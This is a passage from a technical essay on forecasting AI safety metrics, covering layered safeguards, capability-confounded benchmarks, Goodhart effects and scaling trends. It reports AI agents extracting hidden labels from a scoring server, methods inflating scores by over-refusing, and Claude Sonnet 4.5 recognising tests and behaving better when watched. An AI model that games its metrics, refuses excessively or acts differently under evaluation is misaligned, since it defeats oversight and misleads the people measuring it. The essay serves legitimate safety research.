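| Jailbreak resistance | Roughly, for a specified kind of misuse | Good data on attackers and damage |
| PGR | For acceptable error on tasks with known answers | The harm that errors in supervision cause |
| Explained share | No | The chance of overlooking a dangerous mechanism |
| Reconstruction error | No | A link to understanding, and from there to harm |

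### When a modest score is enough

Many researchers don't expect any one technique to be sufficient. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher cited in Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), argues that interpretability is best seen as one layer of protection among several. If so, a technique with a modest score could be worth using even if it would be far from adequate alone.

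The equation for expected harm supports this through $q$. In the example with a billion requests, a second safeguard that catches 99% of the first one's failures lowers $q$ to 0.01 and raises the acceptable failure rate of the first from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$. If each added layer caught only 25% of the failures that reached it, it would take eight layers, all failing independently, to cut failures tenfold.

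The chance that several techniques all fail depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is $10^{-10}$ if the failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

For two layers that fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the same input, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the probability that both fail as

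$$P_{12} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. Two layers that each fail 1% of the time both fail on 0.01% of inputs if $\rho$ is 0. With a correlation of only 0.1, they both fail on 0.11%, eleven times as many. If the first layer rewrites the input before the second one sees it, the formula no longer applies exactly.

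Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such correlations for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their failures had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent failures.

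A layer's own score was a poor guide to how much it improved the combined system. Extra rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions passed to a human as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the harmful actions on its own, did catch a few of those. A forecaster who plotted the rule layer's score would have seen clear progress, even though the combined system let through as many harmful actions as before.

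Yang's attackers didn't adapt to the safeguards. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and the rule layer missed 53% of a set of actions from areas the rules weren't written for. The rules and judges may therefore not be nearly independent against a determined attacker.

There are arguments about whether alignment techniques tend to fail together, but little data. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They concluded that training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong training share almost all their weaknesses. For example, a model that hides its aims during training could defeat all three. Reading and editing a model's internal representations had a different pattern of weaknesses, which supports Nanda's view. But this technique might also fail against a model that is deceptive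 from early on. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory.

Layering safeguards also doesn't remove the need for testing. In the example above, the developer needs only 3 million trials without a failure to show that the first safeguard's failure rate is below $10^{-6}$. But to show that the second catches 99% of the first one's failures, the developer needs about 300 such failures, all caught. If they occur once in a million requests, collecting 300 takes 300 million requests, as many as testing the whole system directly would take. Developers can produce failures faster with a red team or an unsafe version of the model, but they then have to assume that the second safeguard catches natural failures equally well. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about running several independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together more often than independence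 would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them, and measuring how often they do so would take as much testing as testing the whole system directly.

A modest threshold is easier to justify when the other safety layers work in a completely different way. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines that don't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant's designers must get the rest of the required safety from separate mechanisms. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is realistic.

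## Whether a rising safety score reflects safety or general capability

Even if a forecast's threshold is well justified, the progress it extrapolates may not come from the safety technique. A safety score may rise every year because AI models know more and reason better, while the technique works no better than before. The predicted date for crossing the threshold is then a forecast of capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is and found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with general capability. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

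### The capability component

The study covered 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no tuning to follow instructions. All had public weights, and newer models have long since overtaken them. The method has three steps:

1. Run the models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Put the scores in a matrix $B$ with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
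2. Find the first principal component, the direction along which the models differ most. It is a list of twelve weights $v_j$, and model $i$'s capability score is $C_i = \sum_j B_{ij} v_j$.
3. Rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The component explained 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. If the twelve benchmarks were unrelated, it would explain only about a fifth of the variance with so few models. As a second check, Ren and colleagues correlated the safety scores with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models.

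They called a correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. These are some of the results for chat models, with every score arranged so that higher is safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in oversight research) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
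| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists the attacks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
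| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Benchmarks with similar stated purposes sometimes had very different correlations with general capability. ANLI, an older test of robustness to deliberately difficult sentences, had a correlation of 0.82, while resistance to three kinds of jailbreak had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the correlation rather than infer it from what a benchmark is supposed to test.

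The study covered only one of the four families of metrics that forecasters might extrapolate, jailbreak resistance. It left out interpretability because that field lacked established benchmarks, and it did not measure PGR.

### What the date then depends on

Suppose a safety score depends only on capability, so that $S = a + \beta C$, and capability grows by $g$ points a year from its current value $C_0$. The score reaches the threshold $\theta$ when capability reaches $(\theta - a)/\beta$, which happens at

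$$t^* = t_0 + \frac{(\theta - a)/\beta - C_0}{g}$$

The only rate in this formula is the growth of capability. If that growth slows, the predicted date gets later, regardless of how much safety research is done. If $\beta$ is negative, as it would have been for sycophancy in 2024, more capability moves the score away from the threshold.

A high correlation between a safety score and capability doesn't by itself mean that capability has a large effect on the forecast date, because the correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, not how many points the safety score gains. A score that rises only from 70.1 to 70.4 across all models can correlate perfectly with capability and still be far below a threshold of 95.

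### Splitting a trend in two

A regression can separate the contribution of capability from the rest:

$$S_i = a + \beta C_i + \gamma t_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i$ is model $i$'s release date in years and $\varepsilon_i$ is its distance from the fit. The coefficient $\beta$ is the gain from one more point of capability among models of the same date, and $\gamma$ is the yearly gain at constant capability. If capability grows by $g$ points a year, the safety score's total slope is

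$$b = \beta g + \gamma$$

In this invented example, a developer releases a small and a large model every year:

| Year | Small model: capability | Small model: safety | Large model: capability | Large model: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 26 | 40 | 42 |
| 1 | 30 | 36 | 50 | 52 |
| 2 | 40 | 46 | 60 | 62 |

Within each year, a model with 20 more points of capability scores 16 points higher on safety, so $\beta$ is 0.8. The large model of year 0 and the small model of year 2 both have a capability of 40, but the later model scores 4 points higher on safety, so $\gamma$ is 2 points a year. The large models gain 10 points of safety a year, of which 8 come from capability. At that pace they reach a safety threshold of 90 in 2.8 years. They need 4.7 years if capability grows half as fast, and 14 years if it stops growing.

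This calculation depends on the small models, because $S = 2 + C$ and $S = 42 + 10t$ both fit the large models perfectly. From the large models alone, we can't tell whether capability explains all of the trend or none of it. Capability and release date are rarely perfectly correlated in real data, but the most capable models are usually also the newest. If the correlation is 0.95, the standard error of $\gamma$ is about 3.2 times as large as it would be with no correlation. A forecaster therefore needs models of different capability from the same period, which a chart of record-setting models leaves out.

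If the capability score is noisy, or misses abilities that matter for the safety test, the regression usually underestimates $\beta$, and $\gamma$ then includes some of the gain due to capability. $\gamma$ also doesn't isolate the effect of one technique, since developers may have changed several at once or trained on questions like those in the test.

The cleanest comparison is between two copies of the same model, one with the technique and one without. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. In research on corrupted images, for example, early metrics controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them. They would rather build the control into the metric, and their example is calibration. A well-calibrated model that claims 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $p_c$ the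 share of answers that are right at that confidence, the Brier score, a common measure of error in probability forecasts, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always claims 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better. The score can therefore improve when calibration hasn't. Across chat models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for the square root of the first term. The correlation for the square root was higher on two other datasets, at 0.39 and 0.48, so even this measure doesn't fully separate calibration from accuracy.

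PGR has a partial control of the same kind, because it compares the student with a copy of itself that learned from correct answers.

### Objections to the test

A safety property that improves with capability is still worth having. Someone who needs truthful answers doesn't care whether a safety technique or a larger model produced them, and a capability forecast may be the best way to predict when models will give them. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, and advise safety researchers to leave such properties to ordinary progress and work on problems that will persist as models grow. They would also count it as a success if a new technique made a safety property improve with scale. But they deny that more capability makes AI safer overall, since the models that avoided more misconceptions also knew more about weapons. The review *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* similarly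 says that someone might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 can't help design a weapon.

Correlation across models also doesn't show what caused the scores. A rich developer can afford both a more capable model and more safety training, and the correlation with compute doesn't rule this out, because compute also depends on budget. Base models provide better evidence because they haven't been through the tuning stage, where developers do most of their safety training. Among base models, scores on TruthfulQA and ETHICS each still had a 0.70 correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues don't address the objection directly, and their correlations don't justify the claim that capability "determines" a score.

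A weak correlation can also be misleading. The correlation between general capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. Capability may make models better at carrying out harmful requests, and tuning may offset part of that effect. The weak correlation among chat models would then result from two strong effects in opposite directions.

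More recent data clearly show that developers' choices matter. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found little consistent relationship between capability and safety among models from the same developer. Averaged over six developers, capability had a correlation of −0.14 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and 0.26 with resisting jailbreaks. Models from different developers often differed in safety even when their capability was similar.

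The result also depends on which models are in the sample. The chat models in *Safetywashing* ranged from half a billion parameters to well over 100 billion, and a wide range raises correlations. If a linear relationship gives a correlation of 0.80 across the full range, the correlation would be only about 0.55 among models with half the spread in capability. Small samples add noise. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.68, and models from the same family aren't independent.

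Ren and colleagues chose models from many families to avoid this kind of bias, and they report that their analysis changes little with base models. That holds for most of their main results, but the correlation for CrowS-Pairs went from −0.32 among base models to 0.29 among chat models. They recommend repeating the test as training methods change. When Wang and colleagues enlarged their own sample from nine models to 20, the correlation between MMLU and one measure of how well models recognise harmless behaviour fell from 0.85 to 0.16.

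### Evidence since 2024

No one appears to have fully rerun the 2024 test on reasoning models, which are newer and work through a problem at length before answering. Later studies repeat parts of it with other benchmarks and capability measures.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a dominant capability component still explained 79.4% of the variance in a sample of leading models. Some of the old safety benchmarks now look even more like capability tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.92 across 53 models between Chatbot Arena ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that *Safetywashing* examined as an oversight benchmark, is half of the capability measure that Wang and colleagues use.

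The broadest test of newer models' behaviour gives mixed evidence. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty under pressure and accepting correction. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, and a single component explained 60% of the variance. Among the 19 models with a score on Epoch's capabilities index, that component correlated with capability at 0.72, so the two shared 52% of their variance. With so few models, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 78%. Petrova and Burden also point out that the behaviours may be correlated only because developers train for all of them in similar ways.

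Scores on tests that separate a model's behavior from its knowledge tend to have weaker or negative correlations with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) pressured models to make a false statement, then asked them neutral questions about the same fact to find out what they believed. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will use dangerous tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most likely to use them.

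*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) found that, among eight AI agents that operate phones, general ability correlated at 0.91 with taking any relevant action at a risky moment, but at only 0.24 with the share of those actions that were safe. A test that counts every failure to act as safe, instead of scoring only relevant actions, would raise the scores of incapable agents. Its scores could also fall as agents improved, even if their judgment stayed the same.

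Comparisons between models from the same developer are closer to what a forecaster needs. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle situations involving human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on harm avoidance. A forecast that safety would improve with capability would have been wrong for this pair on this benchmark.

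The relationship can also reverse over time. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated misconceptions more often, but even larger models later did better. A regression on the early models would have given a negative $\beta$ and predicted that the score would keep falling. The relationship between capability and resistance to sycophancy may be reversing too. In 2024, resistance fell as models became more capable, but in Petrova and Burden's 2026 scenarios it rose with the general component that correlates with capability. The two studies measured sycophancy differently, so this is only weak evidence of a reversal, but it is a reason to check an old $\beta$ before applying it to new models.

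## What optimisation does to a safety metric

A safety score that doesn't depend on general capability can still mislead a forecaster, because researchers choose methods by their scores and developers train models until the scores improve. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score then keeps improving while the safety it is meant to measure lags behind.

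### Four forms of the Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy metric, caused by optimisation. It distinguishes four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional form comes from noise. If the metric is the goal plus an independent error, $M = G + Z$, then choosing the highest scores also means choosing lucky errors. When both parts are normally distributed, the error averages zero and $\mu$ is the mean of $G$, the expected true value behind a score of $m$ is

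$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \mu + (m - \mu)\,\frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose the true PGRs of many training methods average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the test adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.03. A method with a measured PGR of 0.60 then has an expected true PGR of 0.564. Repeating the test shrinks this error, but every inexact metric has some error.

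In the extremal form, optimisation pushes a system beyond the range in which anyone checked the metric. For example, lower reconstruction error usually goes with a better dictionary, but an infinitely wide dictionary could reach zero error as a useless lookup table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) links the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate, which is a problem for forecasts that rely on extrapolation.

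A causal effect occurs when someone changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a developer who blocks every attack on a fixed list reduces the attack success rate on that list to zero, but new attacks work as well as before. The adversarial form involves another agent with its own aims, such as the AI agents that extracted hidden labels from the server used to calculate their PGR.

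### The overoptimisation law

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens to a goal as optimisation of its metric continues. The metric, or proxy, was the score from a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The proxy reward models were smaller, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and were trained on the gold model's choices.

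In the simplest method, best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far this selection moves the distribution of answers from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, and $d$ is its square root. The gold score, which counts as the true reward, followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

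Here $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how fast further optimisation eats into it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the reward returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the peak is at 5 and the return to zero at 10. The table adds an invented proxy score that rises by 1.2 per unit of distance:

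| Distance $d$ | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 0 |

Suppose success requires a true reward of 3, and optimisation moves the model one unit a year. A forecaster who plots only the proxy predicts success after 2.5 years. One who measures the true reward in years 1 and 2 and extends a line through those values predicts success in year 4. Both forecasts are wrong, because the true reward peaks at 2.5 in year 5. After that, further optimisation raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, and the proxy's curve shows no sign of the change.

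These constants are round numbers for illustration. Reaching $d = 5$ by best-of-$n$ would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, while the largest experiment used 60,000, which is a distance of about 3.2. With the constants of the actual experiments, the gold score did rise and then fall. For reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model towards answers that score well, the law was

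$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

and the reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Reinforcement learning also covered far more distance for the same effect, so $d$ can't be used to compare the two methods.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula for the best-of-$n$ law from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they checked it up to 60,000. They found no formula that fitted the proxy scores well, and extrapolations of those scores from short distances were too low. In this experiment the goal was easier to predict than the metric, but someone forecasting a safety technique usually has data only on the metric.

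A penalty on moving away from the starting model raised the proxy score at a given distance with no measurable gain in the gold score, so a change in method can look like progress when judged by the proxy alone. Larger reward models did help, because they had a smaller $\beta$. Training a new reward model on fresh labels at intervals should also help. The law implies that splitting a run of reinforcement learning into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, gains $\beta d \ln k$, provided the constants stay the same and distances add across stages. This gain comes from the term that causes the downturn, so fresh labels leave the regressional loss unchanged.

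### How far the law carries over to research metrics

Picking the best of many published methods resembles best-of-$n$ selection, but nobody can measure $d$ for a research field. The gold score also came from another language model, which may make the same errors as the proxy where people would not. The law leaves out adversarial effects because the models were too weak to manipulate their reward model, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn against extrapolating it for that reason.

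The downturn may not occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between metric and goal is extreme, and that harm is more likely when extreme gaps are frequent. Nobody has measured the distribution of this gap for the safety metrics that forecasters might extrapolate.

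Work on sparse autoencoders looks like the weak form. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on these networks and found designs with lower reconstruction error. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on autoencoders would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. The team now thinks it would have progressed faster by measuring success on practical tasks. Its approach lost time rather than making models less safe, but a forecaster tracking reconstruction error would have recorded good progress that year.

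### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

The August 2026 study in which Chen and colleagues had AI agents train models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour comes closer to testing the law on research metrics, because it checked optimised methods against a measure that nobody had optimised. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of these alignment failures. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed training methods, spent about 30 minutes per method training a small open model, and received a score. The score for one benchmark is the safety headroom closed:

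$$c = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

where $b$ is the untrained model's score, $s$ is the trained model's and 1 is perfect. The total is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps scores 40%, and one that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety worked on 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%. The agents' lead over the best human proposal for deception was much smaller, at 20%.

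The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

Evidence from other tests is stronger. The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Nearly all the selected methods also did better in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and holds conversations with the model under test, and the gains held on larger models. For two failures, the team audited methods from different parts of the ranking. The audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

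| Method's rank on the benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement in the audit came from moving up to the median method. Above the median, benchmark scores kept rising with little or no further improvement in the audit. The slight worsening on deception is within the noise, so the data show a plateau but no clear downturn. The benchmarks may have contained no more useful information, or the small models may have reached their limit. Returns could also be steady on a logarithmic scale and only look flat. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish these explanations, but a forecaster who extended the benchmark trend from the lower half of the ranking would have expected far more safety than the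 audit found.

When only one prompt-injection benchmark counted, a team closed 70.9% of the headroom on it. On two others, its score fell by 11.9% of the headroom and rose by 2.0%. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, three teams made large gains on their own benchmarks but almost none, on average, on the others.

Refusing more requests was the easiest way to gain points. On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods that the team rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for the methods it accepted.

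In a longer experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten failures at once, this time optimising directly for the Petri audit score. The best accepted score after one day was 17.1 out of 100. Extending a straight line from zero through that point gives 100 before the end of the sixth day, but the actual score after seven days was 21.6. Another method scored 48.0 but was rejected because it made the model refuse harmless requests much more often. A forecaster who ignored the limit on refusals would have recorded more than twice the progress.

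The team also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher. In about 60 hours, the approach closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Petri was also the optimisation target, so it was not the independent check it had been for the small models.

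Chen and colleagues also note that their tests only approximate misbehaviour in real use, and that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They did not check whether the gains survive extensive training on other tasks. They rejected methods that clearly damaged performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following, but the check was coarse. It allowed instruction-following scores to fall in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

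### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

A model can also improve its score by recognising the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports results on about 52,000 prompts from the company's agentic misalignment suite, artificial scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or frame a user for a crime. Earlier Claude models regularly crossed ethical lines in these scenarios, while Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice. But Sonnet 4.5 was also much more likely than its predecessors to consider that it might be in a test, and Anthropic wrote that this made its behaviour in more realistic settings harder to predict.

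Outside testers found the same thing. In AISI's tests, the model spontaneously mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of cases, compared with 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, counted unambiguous references to being evaluated in 58% of cases, up from 22%. Apollo could not rule out that this recognition explained part of the model's low deception rate.

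Anthropic then reduced the recognition directly by finding internal representations associated with artificial scenarios and suppressing them with activation steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations as it runs. According to Google DeepMind, misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, and the suppression raised it to roughly 8%.

The 8% is only a rough estimate of how the model behaves in the real world. The true rate in these scenarios could be higher, because the steering removed only part of the model's recognition that it was being tested. It could also be lower, because steering may change behaviour for unrelated reasons, as Google DeepMind points out. Some of the improvement was probably real. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model with suppressed awareness was still at least as aligned as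 earlier Claude models, so Google DeepMind goes too far in writing that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment.

A simple model shows what recognition does to a trend. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and misbehaves at rate $r$ otherwise, the measured rate is

$$m = (1 - a)\,r$$

where $a$ is the share of test runs it recognises. Hold $r$ at 8% and let $a$ rise from 20% to 60% to 100% over three generations of models. The measured rate falls from 6.4% to 3.2% to zero, a perfectly straight line, although behaviour outside recognised tests hasn't changed. A larger test would not reveal the problem. Even with two failures in 52,000 prompts, the upper 95% limit on the rate is only 0.012%, a precise answer about behaviour in these scenarios.

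Remarks about being tested reveal only part of $a$. In another set of tests, AISI found that Opus 4.1 acted to preserve itself 3.3 times as often as Sonnet 4.5. If such remarks were spread evenly over those tests, their increase from 1.6% to 16.6% could explain a reduction of only about 15%. The rest would have to come from better behaviour or from recognition that the model didn't mention.

Anthropic stopped reporting full results for this suite with the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It explained in the system card, in a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, that the model recognised all three core scenarios, probably even when it did not say so. The series available to forecasters therefore ended just as it reached its floor. In the 2026 system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic does compare alignment across models, and reports that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures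 but fell short of the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Before treating such gains as a trend, a forecaster would need to know how often each model recognised the tests.

### Three reasons for a perfect score

A score can reach its limit because the technique solved the problem, because the test is easy, or because the model recognises the test. Each explanation predicts something different:

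| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The test is easy | Run a model without the technique, then make the test harder | The untreated model also scores well, or scores drop on the harder test |
| The model recognises the test | Suppress recognition, or compare with monitored real use | Behaviour gets worse |
| The technique solved the problem | Have outsiders write new tests and adapt their attacks | The score holds up |

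Checking whether a benchmark is too easy takes little effort, so researchers can do it before the series begins. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. A model that scores above that range has little room to improve, and one that scores below it may lack an ability the test requires. A benchmark that passes can still become too easy for later models, so researchers have to repeat the check.

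Steering experiments that check for test recognition need a control that steers with random directions of the same strength, to show how much of the change comes simply from disturbing the model. Data from ordinary use avoid this problem. Anthropic had another model monitor about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's actions during internal programming work, and the system card reports no increase in worrying behaviour. That is reassuring about programming, but such work seldom gives a model an opportunity for blackmail.

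Only the third check can support a claim of success, and only for the kinds of attack and situation that the outsiders thought of. The explanation for the zero also affects the forecast. If the test was easy, its earlier readings may still be valid, and the forecaster needs a harder test to continue the series. If the model recognised the test, earlier models may have done so less often, so part of the slope may have come from growing recognition. The line would then be too steep even without the final zero.

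## How the trend changes as models grow

A safety score can also change because the models get bigger. Researchers often develop a technique on small models, which are cheap to train, but forecasts usually concern the newest models, which developers train with more compute every year. If the technique works less well on larger models, scores on the newest ones rise more slowly than forecasters would expect from the published improvements, and may even fall.

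### Splitting the yearly change

The earlier split between capability and other progress also works with training compute in place of capability. Let $b_0$ be the yearly gain at a fixed model size, $k$ the change in the score for each tenfold increase in training compute, and $r$ the factor by which compute grows each year. The score on the newest models then changes each year by

$$b = b_0 + k\log_{10} r$$

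Suppose better methods add 6 points a year at a fixed size, each tenfold increase in compute costs 2 points, and compute grows fivefold a year. Since $\log_{10} 5$ is about 0.70, growth costs 1.4 points a year and leaves a gain of 4.6. A gap of 25 points then takes 5.4 years to close instead of 4.2. Other scale effects give very different waits:

| Effect of tenfold compute | Yearly change on the newest models | Years to gain 25 points |
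|---|---|---|
| +2 points | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| −2 points | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| −5 points | 2.5 | 10 |
| −8 points | 0.4 | 61 |

At −8.6 points the score stops rising, even though the technique still improves by 6 points a year on any given model.

The sign of $k$ varies by metric and task. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. As OpenAI's student models got larger, PGR rose on language tasks and fell on chess. A forecaster therefore has to measure $k$ for the metric being forecast.

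### Robustness to attack

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how model size affects the success of attacks. They tested two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. An automated attack added a short string of tokens to each input. The attack success rate was the share of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

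Without safety training, size had no consistent effect. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, a drop of roughly 25 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

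The team then tried adversarial training, in which a model repeatedly trains on new attacks against it. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute. The final success rates for the attack used in training differ little by model size because they are all close to zero.

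The effect of size reappeared when the attacker put the string 90% of the way through the prompt. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. With the string at the start, no model was reliably protected. A forecaster studying the same models could therefore find that size helps or that it has no effect, depending on the attack.

Attackers get more compute over time too. Howe and colleagues estimated how much attack compute, $A$, it takes to succeed 2% of the time against a model that has had adversarial training with compute $D$. On logarithmic axes the relationship had a slope below 1 at every model size:

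$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If the slope were 0.7, for example, doubling $D$ would multiply $A$ by only 1.6, so the attacker would gain if both sides doubled their compute. But larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage if this continues. Part of that advantage comes from the fact that every attack has to query the model, and larger models take more compute to run. The extra compute does little to stop a person who finds a jailbreak with a few dozen well-chosen prompts.

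### Oversight of stronger systems

When one AI system oversees another, both may grow. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models this as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to evade it. Each model gets an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the system's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

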